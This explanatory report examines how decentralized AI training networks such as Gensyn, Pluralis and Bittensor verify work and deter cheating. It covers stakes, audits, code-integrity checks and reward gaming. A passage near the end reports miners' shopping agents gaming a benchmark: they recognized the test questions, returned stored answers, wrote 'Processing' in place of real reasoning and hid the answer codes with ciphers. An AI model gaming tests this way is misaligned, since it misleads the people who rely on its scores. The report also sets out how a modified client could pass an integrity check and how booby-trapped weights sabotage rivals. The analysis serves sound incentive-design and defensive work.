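Verde guarantees that if at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts that provider's result and proves that every provider with a different result was wrong. If all are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's false result.

The guarantee also fails if all the providers on a job return the same wrong answer, because the referee only checks work that is disputed. If one party controls 20% of the accounts and the network picks two at random for each job, both will belong to that party about 4% of the time. A third provider would reduce this to 0.8% but require 50% more computation. The assumption is therefore weakest where Sybil identities cost little.

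Providers can also fail together without conspiring. Arun and colleagues warn about providers that rent machines in the same data center and so share its faults.

### From catching to punishing

The loser of a dispute pays nothing unless the network attaches a penalty to the ruling, and Verde has no penalties of its own. Arun and colleagues leave to future work how to pay providers for running jobs and taking part in disputes.

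In its later description of Verde, Gensyn sketches how penalties could also reduce the amount of computation. One provider trains the whole model and commits to its checkpoints. The blockchain picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a verifier reruns only that interval. Gensyn argues that a rational provider will stay honest if the penalty for cheating far exceeds the reward for the job.

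The condition for a profitable penalty gives a milder requirement. Suppose the job has 20 intervals, and each pays 10 and costs 6 to do honestly or 1 to fake, as in the earlier example. A provider that fakes m intervals saves 5m, and the verifier catches it with probability m/20. To deter this, the loss on being caught must exceed

5m ÷ (m/20) = 100,

however many intervals the provider fakes. The pay for the whole job is 200. A network that withheld all of it until after the check would therefore deter a free rider without any stake.

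The provider needs a stake if the network pays as the work proceeds, or if verifiers are unreliable. If the verifier does its job only 40% of the time, the loss must exceed 250, so the provider must stake more than 50 on top of its pay. A provider that wants to corrupt a single interval for reasons other than money would escape the random check 95% of the time.

### Solvers, verifiers and whistleblowers

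Gensyn's plan for stakes is older than Verde. Its *Litepaper* (2022) describes a market in which a submitter posts and pays for a training task, and three other kinds of participant do the work and check it.

While training the model, a solver keeps a record called a proof-of-learning, made up of saved checkpoints and notes on which data it used between them. A verifier reruns parts of this record and measures how far its own weights end up from the solver's. RepOps did not exist yet, so honest results would differ slightly, and verifiers would first repeat sample runs to learn how large a difference to expect. The blockchain would reject any work that differed by more than that.

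A whistleblower repeats the verifier's calculations and, if it finds a mistake, starts a Truebit-style dispute, with the blockchain as referee. A whistleblower that wins receives a reward from the solver's and verifier's deposits.

Gensyn borrowed Truebit's planted errors and jackpots to keep whistleblowers working when nobody cheats, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Whistleblowers would put down deposits too. They would join when few others were active and leave when competition made jackpots less likely.

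The *Litepaper* does not give the size of the deposits or the share a cheat would lose, so no one can test whether they would deter cheating. Its simulation measured only speed. On a laptop processor, the checks added about 46% to the time needed to train a small model that recognizes handwritten digits, far less than repeating the work seven times, as in Truebit's method.

The proof-of-learning was a weak foundation, because any tolerance for honest differences also leaves room for cheating. Arun and colleagues note that researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on this kind of check. Gensyn now labels the *Litepaper* out of date. Its list of changes since then includes a different blockchain, a stronger audit strategy and "stronger game theoretic guarantees", but no new deposit rules.

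### What runs in late 2026

Gensyn opened a public test network in March 2025. Its best-known project there, RL Swarm, came closest to training by strangers. Each participant ran a complete small language model (with 1.5 billion parameters, for example), not one stage of a larger model, and improved it by exchanging answers and criticism with other participants. The project has since stopped, and according to Gensyn's documentation in November 2026, no official swarms were running.

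Verde went into use for a different task, in which providers checked a finished model's output. This involves no backward pass and no changing weights. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system in which an AI model evaluates other models' answers and people can check its verdicts. In the first demonstration, models from RL Swarm bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence emerged, and Judge decided which answer was right.

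Gensyn has since concentrated on Delphi, a prediction market that AI models settle. Gensyn (2026) announced its launch on April 22, after a trial on the test network. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* calls the settlement a "tiered AI judge". According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, chief executive Ben Fielding said that anyone can rerun the model's reasoning to check a result. By October 2026, the company's home page, *machines that predict the future*, gave prediction as Gensyn's mission.

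People can rerun a result with Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), released in March 2026, which uses RepOps to run finished models. Each run produces a receipt with hashes of the model, prompt, settings and output, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the run and compare. REE takes no deposits, so a failed check exposes a false claim, but its maker loses no money.

Gensyn's token could support stakes. Gensyn (2025) announced a sale of the token in December and said the token would coordinate payments, "staking & security" and governance. According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, the token launched on April 29, 2026. However, Gensyn's documentation from November appears to mention stakes and slashing for training work only in the outdated *Litepaper*.

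Gensyn is still working on training. By early December 2026, it had introduced open-1b, which it calls "the first model you don't have to trust", and was training a larger model, open-8b. It says others can audit the training of both. This is progress in catching false work, but it does not show that anyone who submits such work would lose money.

### What a stage peer would have to commit to

Verde assumes that the client fixes the starting weights, the data and the sequence of operations in advance, so any provider can redo the whole job from the beginning. Nobody can fully specify a stage peer's job in advance, because much of it depends on what other peers do during the run.

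In the earlier example, a peer runs stage 4 of seven, and four other peers hold the same layers. To repeat an hour of its work, a second machine needs the peer's starting weights and optimizer state, the activations from stage 3, the activation gradients from stage 5, the order in which the peer processed its batches, and any averaged weights the peer took in during that hour.

Arun and colleagues made RepOps reproducible only for programs that run on a single graphics card, and left pipeline-parallel work to future research. REE can now split a trained model across several cards in one machine and produce identical output whether the model has one partition or eight, so splitting a model into stages doesn't have to break reproducibility. But those cards have a single owner, and the model's weights don't change as they would during training.

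If strangers ran the pipeline's stages, the sender and receiver would both have to sign a hash of every transfer of activations or gradients. Otherwise, if the workers running stages 3 and 4 gave the referee different versions of the activations passed between them, the referee could not tell which worker had changed them.

Gauntlet's loss test can penalize honest peers for another peer's false numbers. Signed hashes would avoid this because each peer's output would be checked against its own signed input. An honest peer at stage 5 that receives garbage and processes it correctly would pass, and only the peer whose output does not follow from its input would fail. A peer that computes correctly on poisoned text would also pass.

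Averaging needs its own record, so each of the five peers would commit to its weights before the merge and to the result afterward. The next hour's work would then start from weights that the referee can check. The peers would also have to add the five copies in a fixed order, for the same reason that RepOps fixes the order inside a matrix multiplication. Settling a dispute about the average would take fairly little work, since the referee needs only the disputed block of weights from each peer.

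### What it would cost

For a rough estimate, take a model with 7.5 billion parameters in seven stages of five peers, training on 9,000 tokens per second. At the 67 megabytes of activations per passage that Snewin calculated, and assuming gradients of the same size, each peer at a middle stage would have to keep the following to defend one day's work:

| Record | Size per peer per day |
|---|---|
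| Activations and gradients received, uncompressed | about 5 TB |
| The same, compressed a hundredfold | about 50 GB |
| 20 checkpoints of weights and optimizer state | about 260 GB |
| Hashes of every transfer | about 5 MB |

With compression, the records fit on an ordinary disk. A machine that checked one of the day's 20 intervals would download one checkpoint and a twentieth of the inputs. Together these are about 15 GB, which takes about 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second.

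The other peers at stage 4 are the natural choice to run the second copy because they already have suitable hardware. But their weights have drifted from the audited peer's, so a checker would have to load that peer's checkpoint and pause its own work for the interval. If the network checked one interval in 20, audits would use about 5% of the stage's computing.

Reproducibility would cost far more than the audits. Nobody knows in advance which interval the network will check, so every peer would have to use RepOps all the time. At 67%, the lowest overhead measured for training, the cost of honest work in the running example rises from 6 to 10 per day, which is the peer's entire pay. The network would have to pay 14 per day to keep the peer's profit at 4.

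A cheat would also save more, 9 a day instead of 5. Even if exact comparison caught every false interval the network checked, deterring the cheat at a 5% audit rate would require a total loss of 180, or a stake of 166 after subtracting the day's pay. The earlier example, with imperfect audits but ordinary software, needed only 101. If one person owned two of the five peers, a randomly chosen checker would be an accomplice a quarter of the time, and the stake would have to rise to 226.

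Some peers would lose that stake without having harmed the model. A peer that secretly used the ordinary, faster software would save 4 a day and still train its layers well, but it would fail the audit because the last digits of its results would differ.

An audited peer might also delete its records or go offline. The network would have to count missing records as a failed audit, since otherwise any dishonest peer could avoid the penalty this way. But then an honest peer with a broken disk or connection would also lose its deposit. Gensyn's list of changes since the *Litepaper* includes a new way to prove that evidence remains available, which may be meant to address this problem.

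Disputes also need a referee, and Gensyn's *Verde*, a short summary of the protocol, suggests a program on a blockchain or a jury of verifiers. But Arun and colleagues point out that Ethereum's programs cannot handle floating-point numbers directly, and they left an on-chain referee to future work. Gensyn's recent research on disputes, such as *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* from July 2026, concerns votes on real-world outcomes, as in a prediction market.

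Timing is the hardest part. Verde can guarantee a correct result because a client that delegates a whole job can wait for the dispute to end before accepting it. Pipeline training has to continue during the dispute, so a ruling may take the stake from the right peer hours after the false numbers have affected the weights of every stage. To undo their effect, the network would have to return all 35 peers to the last undisputed checkpoint. If the ruling came three hours after the false batch, this would discard at least 105 peer-hours of work, nearly all of it honest.

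## Why does Pluralis train without stakes, and what does it use instead?

Pluralis neither pays the strangers who help train its models nor takes deposits from them. Someone who wants to save electricity can stay out, so the free rider of the earlier examples has little reason to join. The company does not seem to have published its reasons for doing without stakes, but one clear obstacle is that it has no process yet for establishing that a peer cheated.

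A deposit would also put off some volunteers, although Pluralis' 2026 run could have done without a few of them. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 distinct clients that asked to join, 404 of which never got in. Nearly nine in ten of the rejected requests arrived while the run was full.

Pluralis hopes eventually to motivate contributors by giving them a share of the finished model.

### A share of the model instead of wages

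Alexander Long founded Pluralis to develop an approach he calls Protocol Learning, in which many parties train one model in stages and later run it together. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) argues that volunteers alone will never supply enough computing to train a leading model, so contributors need a way to profit. He proposes giving them partial ownership of the model. Users would have to go through the network, which could charge them and pay the owners.

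This only works if no participant can get all the weights. Anyone who had them could run the model privately or sell access at a lower price, and the shares would lose their value. Long therefore wants each participant to hold only some of the weights. Pluralis is also working on ways to stop even one stage's weights from leaving a machine, which would make it harder for a second machine to repeat a peer's work in a Gensyn-style dispute.

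The 2026 run did not fully meet this condition. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the complete weights, but Pluralis ran machines at all seven stages throughout, so it had all of them.

### What a small share deters

A peer that spoils a model it partly owns also spoils its own share, but the other owners bear most of the damage.

In the running example, honest work costs 6 a day and faking it costs 1. Suppose 35 peers train for 40 days in return for equal shares, each worth 400, or 10 per day of work, which makes the model worth 14,000. A peer that fakes its work throughout saves 200 and loses one thirty-fifth of the damage it does, so faking leaves it worse off only if the damage exceeds 7,000, half the model's value. If the damage is 10% of the model's value, the owners together lose 1,400, but the cheat loses only 40 and is 160 better off.

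Ownership can therefore deter cheating that wrecks the model, as zeroed activations did in Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiment. It does much less to deter cheating that leaves the model nearly intact. For example, a peer that sends back zeros instead of running the backward pass saves about 160 over the 40 days, while its share keeps most of its value.

Larger owners have more reason to be honest. Someone who runs ten of the 35 peers and fakes the work of all ten loses overall once each fake peer does more than 700 of damage, a tenth of the threshold for an owner with one peer. In a big run, however, most shares would be small. The 2026 run had 176 outside operators, and if they owned the model equally, each would have about 0.6%. A saving of 200 would then outweigh any damage below 35,200.

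The deterrent would be stronger if the network could cancel a cheating peer's share, because the share would then act as a stake that grows each day the peer works. In the earlier example, with a 4.5% daily chance of detection, a peer had to lose more than 111 when caught for cheating to be unprofitable. A peer that earns 10 a day in shares would have more than that to lose from day 12. Before then, faking work is still profitable if the peer can return under a new name. Canceling a share also requires the same proof of cheating as slashing.

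This assumes that contributors trust the promise of shares. If they value the shares at 5 a day instead of 10, honest work loses them 1 a day, while faking the work still earns them 4. Doubts about the shares could therefore attract cheats and discourage honest peers, except those who take part because they like the project.

### Points, so far without payment

Long wrote in 2025 that Pluralis would begin large runs in which contributors earned ownership, but so far they have earned points. According to Pluralis' *Points & Leaderboard*, as of May 2026, a contributor's score is the computation their machines have done, in PFLOP (quadrillions of arithmetic operations), plus 1 PFLOP for each hour each machine is connected. A public leaderboard ranks contributors by score.

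The credit for staying connected is very small. Nvidia's L40S, a common card in the 2026 run, has a peak speed of 362 trillion operations per second, and the stages open to outsiders ran at about 20% of peak speed. At that rate, an L40S would process about 260 PFLOP in an hour, and a machine that only stayed connected would need about 260 hours to earn the same credit.

The rest of the score depends on how much a machine processes, not on whether its results are correct. Machines report these figures themselves, so a modified program might be able to inflate them. If Pluralis ever turned points into shares, it would need a better measure of each machine's contribution.

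Pluralis told contributors in May 2026 that no financial reward was tied to the score "at this stage". It seems to have announced no stake, token or payment since. In November 2026 its home page still described the goal as models "owned by the collective", without explaining how Pluralis would divide ownership. Some contributors may already be collecting points in the hope of a later reward, which would give them a reason to game the score.

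### From a code check to the Authorizer

Pluralis' first public run was Node0, which began training a model with 7.5 billion parameters in September 2025. More than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part. The run's main protection against dishonest peers was a check that each contributor was running an unmodified copy of the client, the program that does the training work. Snewin called this a weak form of verification. He suggested adding checks on the work done at each stage and training methods that tolerate false contributions.

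Pluralis' newer system, Agora, has a gatekeeper called the Authorizer, which runs on the company's servers. It can check four things before admitting a machine:

- Capability: the machine is fast enough for its job. The 2026 run required at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory, a 200 Mbit/s download speed and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.
- Integrity: the machine is running an official, unmodified version of the client.
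- Reachability: other peers can connect to it.
- Accountability: its operator has logged in, so Pluralis can bar the machine or the whole account.

The Authorizer then gives the machine a short-lived credential, a signed statement that links the operator's identity to a cryptographic key. When two peers connect, each checks the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential. Each peer also has to sign part of the exchange with its own private key, so copying someone else's credential is not enough to get in. The peers can do this without contacting the Authorizer.

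Pluralis removes a peer by declining to renew its credential. This is simple, but a dishonest peer may be able to continue until the credential expires. The Authorizer also assigns each machine to whichever stage needs capacity, which makes it harder for one person to gather several accounts at the same stage.

A barred contributor loses little, because the login is an account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and opening another is free. Pluralis limits each account to two active machines, but a determined person could get around that by opening more accounts. A replacement machine does have to wait. In the 2026 run, clients that got in had typically been trying for 5.8 hours, and a new machine then spent 500 training steps, or about seven hours, catching up before it counted as a full participant. A contributor who lost their reputation therefore lost about half a day's participation,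 plus any points on the old account.

The Authorizer also cannot tell whether an admitted peer is cheating. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator cannot connect to a contributor's machine to confirm that it is doing its work. A second program, the Health Monitor, checks for machines at the wrong stage, machines without authorization and forged progress reports. Other alerts warn of a rising loss or exploding gradients. These can show that something has gone wrong with the run, but none of them repeats a peer's calculation.

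In May 2026, Pluralis wrote that defense against peers who join to disrupt training was "not yet implemented in Agora today". This still seems to be true of checking the numbers that peers send, which matters most here. Pluralis researchers have published a detector for false activations and gradients, but Avraham and colleagues do not mention using it in the run. The system's documentation from November 2026 describes signed records and authenticated peers, but no test of whether a stage's output is correct.

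### How far can a code check be trusted?

A code check relies on information from the machine being checked. In the simplest version, the client computes a hash of its own files and sends it to the Authorizer, which compares it with the hash of the official version. But the contributor owns the machine and can read the client's code, which Pluralis has published, so they can write a program that sends the correct hash and then does something else.

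Changing the question each time makes it harder to replay an old answer, but a dishonest peer can keep an unaltered copy of the client and use it to compute the right response. The peer may not need to alter the client at all, because it relies on the operating system, graphics driver and mathematical libraries, all of which the machine's owner controls. An altered library could return zeros to an unaltered client.

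The credential does not solve this because it proves only that a peer holds a certain private key, not that it is running a certain program. According to Pluralis' *Running Agora*, the key is a file on the contributor's disk, so a contributor could pass the check with the official client and then give the key to another program. Repeating the check at each renewal would limit how long the other program could use the key, but it would not stop a program that could pass the check itself.

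Some processors offer stronger evidence by measuring the software they load and signing the result with a key built into the chip, which the owner cannot easily extract. This evidence is reliable only if the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody with physical access to the machine breaks the protection. Most consumer graphics cards lack this feature, and most machines in the 2026 run used consumer cards.

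The check is still useful against people who have outdated software or won't put much effort into cheating. In the running example, if building a fake client took work worth 100 and saved 5 a day, the builder would need 20 days to break even. That might deter one person, but if the builder shared the program, everyone else could cheat for almost nothing.

Some of Agora's own safety rules also rely on the client to enforce them. A worker that fails two of its last three rounds of weight averaging shuts itself down, but a modified client could ignore this rule. Avraham and colleagues tested machines that failed every round and refused to leave, and found that training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected peers completed a round. At a stage with 16 machines, three such peers would bring the share below 85%.

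### Which parts Pluralis kept for itself

The 2026 run, called Pluralis-8B, lasted from May 14 to June 23. Pluralis trained alone for the first 5,000 steps, then admitted up to about 60 outsiders at a time, but only to the five middle stages. The table shows how it divided the work once the run was full, with computing capacity in trillions of operations per second.

| Part of the model | Layers | Pluralis machines | Outside machines | Peak capacity |
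|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4,030 |
| Five middle stages | 20 | 20 | about 60 | 27,658 |
| Last stage | 6 | 16 | 0 | 8,061 |

An outsider therefore could not feed in different text or report a false loss, as a miner in IOTA could.

Nearly every batch still passed through at least one outsider's machine. If the 16 machines at each of the five middle stages shared the work equally, only about one batch in a thousand would have passed through Pluralis' machines at all five, and a single dishonest outsider would have handled about 6% of all batches.

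Only Pluralis' machines averaged the weights at each stage. Outsiders sent in their copies of the weights and received the average, so they could not falsify the averaging itself. IOTA's paired miners address that same problem. Avraham and colleagues chose this arrangement for reliability, because an outsider who disconnected partway through would have spoiled part of the average for everyone.

Outsiders could still send false weights. Each peer's copy of the weights contributed to the average in proportion to the number of samples the peer had processed, and in the published algorithm each peer counts its own samples. If one peer among 16 claimed ten times as much work as each of the others, its copy would make up 40% of the average. Pluralis could have checked the claim against its relay programs' counts of the batches each peer had received, but the algorithm does not include such a check.

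According to its public dashboard, Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing on May 19, the day before the first large group of outsiders joined. Around the end of May, when the run was full, it probably supplied about 56% of the capacity, assuming that its machines in the middle stages were as powerful as those in the first stage. On that basis, outsiders owned more than half of the machines but supplied about 44% of the capacity.

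The run gives good evidence that this kind of training can cope with strangers who come and go. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps after a large group left at once. The run gives little evidence about strangers who send false numbers. Avraham and colleagues' deliberate tests covered machines that froze or disconnected, and their account of the run mentions no attacks or barred accounts, so either nobody attacked or the attacks went unnoticed.

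### Direct routing in September 2026

In September 2026, Pluralis tested its redesigned system, in which each worker chooses which next-stage worker receives its activations. The run trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as the previous run.

Direct routing gives the workers more responsibility. In Pluralis-8B, the relays saw everything that one stage sent to another, so Pluralis could in principle have saved samples and checked them later. With direct routing, only the sender and the receiver have the data, so settling a dispute between them would take signed records of each transfer, as it would under Gensyn's method. Pluralis requires signatures on the records that coordinate the run, but these are separate from the activations.

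Each worker chooses the next machine. The official client picks the least busy worker, but a modified client could send most of its batches to an accomplice. This would undermine methods such as IOTA's CLASP, which need random routes.

For coordination, by contrast, contributors now depend more on Pluralis. In Pluralis-8B, the machines in the run jointly stored the records that peers used to find one another. Those lookups became nine to ten times slower on Pluralis' machines once outsiders joined. Pluralis has since replaced this system with a central Metadata Store on its own servers. An outsider can no longer slow access to other people's records or lose them, but a fault at Pluralis could stop new peers from finding the run.

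The first and last stages now matter even more. Machines in the first stage choose batches from their assigned text and collect the reported losses, while those in the last stage compute the losses and start the backward pass. The new documentation does not specify whether outsiders may run either stage. Avraham and colleagues point out that their compression method has made the first stage about as light as a middle one, which could allow Pluralis to open it to contributors. A stranger could then decide what text enters the model, which Pluralis-8B never allowed.

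## What has reward gaming in these networks looked like?

Pluralis has so far given its contributors only points, but Bittensor's subnets have paid tokens with a market price for years. Participants there have found several ways to raise their pay without doing the intended work, according to accounts that come mostly from subnet operators. Few of these accounts include the number of people involved.

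### A contest with one winner

Before IOTA, subnet 9 ran a contest that began in November 2023. Each miner trained a complete language model alone and published it on Hugging Face. Validators downloaded the models and measured each one's perplexity on random samples from a large public dataset. Macrocosmos, the operator, estimates in *LLM pretraining* (2024) that miners had earned about $5 million by August 2024.

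Validators compared every pair of models on each batch of text. A model's win rate R was the share of these comparisons that it won, and its share of the pay was

e^(R_i/0.01) / Σ_j e^(R_j/0.01).

A lead of five percentage points in win rate multiplied a model's pay by about 150, so the best model received about 96% of the miners' emissions. Macrocosmos chose this rule because people mostly want the best model available. Under this rule, miners also had no reason to enter many mediocre models under different names.

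The rule made copying attractive because all the models were public, so a miner could download the leader's, change it slightly and hope to win a few more batches. To prevent this, validators reduced the older model's loss by 0.5% before each comparison. An exact copy lost every batch to the original, and a new model had to score below about 8.56 to beat an older one with a perplexity of 8.60.

Winner-takes-all pay also encouraged hoarding. A miner who already received 96% of the pay gained almost nothing by publishing a better model, and doing so would have given rivals a better starting point. Macrocosmos describes the ideal strategy as having one model at the top of the leaderboard and several stronger ones in reserve. Suppose the leader had published a model scoring 8.60, where lower is better, and kept others at 8.50 and 8.40. If a rival took the lead with 8.55, the leader could win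 it back the same day by publishing the 8.50 model. Until then, everyone else would be building on a worse model.

In August 2024, Macrocosmos opened a parallel contest with a margin of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and it was preparing a version in which the margin would shrink over time. A smaller margin lets smaller improvements displace the leader, which makes it riskier to hold back a better model. But it also makes a lightly altered copy more likely to win, so lowering the margin to deter hoarding made copying easier.

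### Models that rivals could not train further

Macrocosmos wanted miners to build on each other's published models, but it describes two ways a miner could prevent this without losing its score.

The first exploit was to multiply the weights attached to rarely active neurons in the model's last layers by a large factor. This made the model's predictions slightly worse, but anyone who resumed training got enormous gradients that wrecked the rest of the weights.

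The second was to shrink the weights just before a normalization layer. The layer rescales its input, so the model's output hardly changed. Macrocosmos says that the gradients on such tiny weights vanish and training stalls. If the rescaling were exact, the gradients would grow as the weights shrank, which would also make the model hard to train.

Macrocosmos calls these two "known examples" but doesn't say how many miners used them. It was monitoring submissions and attacking its own system to learn how to spot such models. *Pre-Training*, Macrocosmos' index of its posts about the subnet, lists an October 31, 2024 post on the "ghoulish, trick-or-treat tactics" that miners were using there.

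Unlike a free rider, a miner who booby-trapped a model saved no compute, because the miner had already done all the training. The validators measured only how well a model predicted text, so a miner lost no pay for damage that left the predictions intact.

### Training for the test

Subnet 9's miners also adapted to the score without deception. Validators sampled their test text from a dataset called FineWeb Edu, and Macrocosmos acknowledges that miners therefore had no incentive to train on anything else. The table gives the perplexities (lower is better) that Macrocosmos reported for three models with about seven billion parameters.

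| Model | FineWeb Edu (scored) | Wikitext | Falcon RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet 9's best | 8.59 | 7.08 | 13.65 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.94 | 6.56 | 11.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.18 | 4.93 | 9.11 |

The subnet's best model beat Falcon-7B on the dataset that determined pay but lost to it on the other two, RefinedWeb and Wikitext. Falcon had an advantage on RefinedWeb because it was trained largely on that dataset, but that does not explain its win on Wikitext. Macrocosmos' conclusion that its models matched Falcon-7B on every benchmark overstates these results.

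The contest did resist simple memorization, because validators drew new samples each time from a dataset too large to memorize. To get a low perplexity, a miner had to train a model that predicted that kind of text well.

### What changed after the contest

Macrocosmos replaced the contest with IOTA in June 2025. Its *Subnet 9 IOTA* lists two problems with the old design, which were hoarding and the need for each miner's hardware to hold a whole model. In November 2025, co-founder Will Squires gave a commercial reason in *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos*, telling Kassab that the contest had matured but still could not compete with centralized labs.

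Squires also said, "We've been exploited left, right and centre," referring to the company's experience on Bittensor in general, where it has run several subnets, and not to IOTA in particular. Squires described IOTA's miners as a mix of professional mining teams, AI engineers working in their spare time and "nameless crypto pirates".

By March 2025, Macrocosmos had concluded from its other subnets that the more complex a scoring method is, the more likely participants are to exploit it, as it wrote when introducing an experiment on its text-generation subnet. IOTA's current rules are in tension with this lesson because they use several separate measurements of a miner's activations to make faking hard. Each extra measurement prevents some fakes but also adds a rule that miners can try to exploit.

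Lidin and colleagues identify two ways to collect pay in Gauntlet without computing anything. A peer can copy another's update and post it before the round closes, or register several accounts and upload the same update from each. They do not report how often either happened. Their defense tests whether an update improves the model more on the peer's assigned text than on other text, which makes pure copying unprofitable.

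However, that test records only whether the difference is positive or negative, so a peer might pass by adding a small amount of real training on its own text to someone else's update. It would have to download the other update, combine the two and upload the result before the deadline, which limits the tactic to peers with fast connections. Lidin and colleagues' simulations covered peers that processed extra data or fell behind, but not peers that copied updates.

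Some gaming on Gauntlet may even have been useful, since it probably helped the first run improve faster than a conventional one in the first half. By the end, the two models scored about the same on the common-sense test and on two others (71.4% against 71.9%, and 59.2% against 58.9%). The early lead would have faded like this if some peers had tuned their updates to lower the loss immediately, which the score rewarded, at the expense of later progress. But early leads disappear for many other reasons, and nobody recorded what each peer did.

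The clearest example of passing a check without doing the work comes from a subnet that doesn't train models. Its miners submit shopping agents, programs that find products to match a request, and the best agent earns the emissions. *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* (Schilbe) reports that agents that did no shopping dominated the leaderboard within weeks. They recognized the test questions and returned stored product codes, scoring above 90%. Some wrote only the word "Processing" where they were supposed to record their reasoning. The first cheating agents had the answers in plain text in their code. As operators got better at spotting this, some miners hid the codes with simple ciphers, and others hid keywords from the test in their programs.

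### Validators who copied each other's scores

Validators, who check the miners' work, have gamed their rewards too. A Bittensor validator earns more when its scores for miners are close to the consensus of the other validators, and the chain used to publish all scores immediately. Some validators stopped evaluating miners and submitted the published scores as their own. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, reported that copiers received at least as much credit as honest validators.

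A copier can earn more than an honest validator because honest validators disagree. Suppose three validators with equal stakes test a miner and give it weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The consensus weight is 0.25. The chain cuts the third validator's weight to the consensus, and the first earns a smaller share of that miner's rewards because its weight was lower. A copier who submits 0.25 avoids both losses. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, many large copiers used to compute the stake-weighted median of the published scores, which gave them better returns than any single honest validator.

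High returns also attract delegators, token holders who lend their stake to a validator for a share of its earnings. A successful copier could therefore gain influence over scores it had never tested.

Opentensor's remedy for score copying was a scheme called commit-reveal. A validator first publishes a hash of its scores combined with a random number, and reveals both later. Until then, a copier can see only old scores. Without the random number, a validator that gave the same scores twice would publish the same hash twice, and a copier could match the second hash to the scores already revealed for the first. If the revealed scores do not match the hash, the chain keeps the validator's previous ones.

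Opentensor tested the scheme on about two days of past data from 30 subnets, adding an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. Opentensor then looked for the shortest delay at which the copier earned less per token than the median validator.

| Delay needed | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 6 hours | 3 |
| 8.4 to 13.2 hours | 8 |
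| 15.6 to 22.8 hours | 4 |
| No delay up to 22.8 hours was enough | 10 |

Copying remained worthwhile even on the 20 subnets where some delay worked. Validators keep 18% of what their delegators earn, so a copier who quit and delegated to an honest validator would receive only 82% of that validator's rate. Copying is worthwhile as long as it earns more than that, which it did on all 30 subnets. Even on the five that penalized it most, it earned about 95% of an honest validator's rate.

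Subnet 9 was among the ten subnets where no delay was enough to prevent copying, probably because of its winner-takes-all rule. The same model could earn nearly all the pay for days, so the previous day's scores were usually still correct. Bittensor's guide says that nothing can prevent copying if miners' rankings barely change, and it advises subnet owners to design tasks that require continual improvement.

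Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners, who may lose their places before the chain counts their scores. Opentensor therefore recommended extending newcomers' protection from removal by the length of the delay.

In July 2024, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* proposed an additional penalty for copying, to work alongside commit-reveal. According to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*, an updated version of commit-reveal launched in December 2024. The chain now encrypts scores so that they unlock automatically after a set time. In 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted a staking company's claim that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators was "now negligible", though the company had a commercial interest in saying so. Even if it was right, a copier who earns the same as an honest validator still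 makes more profit, because it pays nothing for testing.

When validators copy, fewer real audits take place, though the number of validators appears unchanged. If copying validators were responsible for half of the audits in the running example, the true audit rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the required stake would rise from 101 to 212.

Opentensor proposed two other defenses. The first would send validators occasional test cases with known correct scores, similar to Truebit's planted errors, with a penalty large enough to make up for the tests' rarity. The second, for subnets where nobody learns the true quality of a miner's work, would pay two validators according to how much more their scores agree on the same miner than on unrelated miners. A validator that gives everyone the same score would then earn nothing.

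### Do Bittensor's rewards follow quality?

If validators copy each other and miners study how they are scored, pay may have little to do with useful work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the largest study of this question, used 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 accounts on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company.

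For each subnet, they calculated the correlation between accounts' rewards and their stake, and between rewards and a measure of performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |
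| Stake and performance | 0.45–0.65 | about 0 |

They conclude that stake drives rewards and quality has little effect on them, especially for miners. A strong link between stake and rewards is unsurprising for validators, because the chain pays them partly according to their stake.

The correlation between miners' stake and pay is harder to interpret. Lui and Sun describe payment formulas in which a miner's pay depends on validators' scores, not on its own stake. Causation may run from pay to stake, since miners who earn a lot and keep their tokens on the network end up with larger stakes.

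Their performance measure for miners is a "trust" score, which reflects how far validators agree about a miner rather than the quality of its work. If every validator gives a miner the same low score, the miner can have high trust and, appropriately, low pay. On a winner-takes-all subnet, validators may agree about dozens of miners while paying only one. The weak correlation between trust and pay is therefore poor evidence that good work goes unrewarded. Testing that would require a measure of quality that does not come from the validators.

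Lui and Sun propose changing the formula so that trust counts for more. In their simulations, paying miners by trust alone raised the correlation between trust and pay by 0.36, while a simple bonus of up to 20% raised it by less than 0.01. The simulations recalculate past payments and assume that behavior would not have changed. But if trust determined pay, miners and validators would have a reason to raise trust, for example by agreeing on scores in advance.

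Lui and Sun have firmer evidence that stake is concentrated. On a typical subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake, and on more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority. A handful of parties could therefore have decided which miners got paid. Lui and Sun suggest capping each account's counted stake at the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of accounts needed for a majority to about 20%. But a large holder could keep most of its influence by dividing its tokens among many accounts.

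Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures may not describe the network today.

### Counting accounts on Gensyn's test network

When Gensyn announced its token sale in December 2025, it reported that more than 165,000 users had taken part in its test network. Buyers who had participated received bonus tokens from a reserve of 2% of the supply, and the size of each bonus depended mostly on how much the buyer had done on the network.

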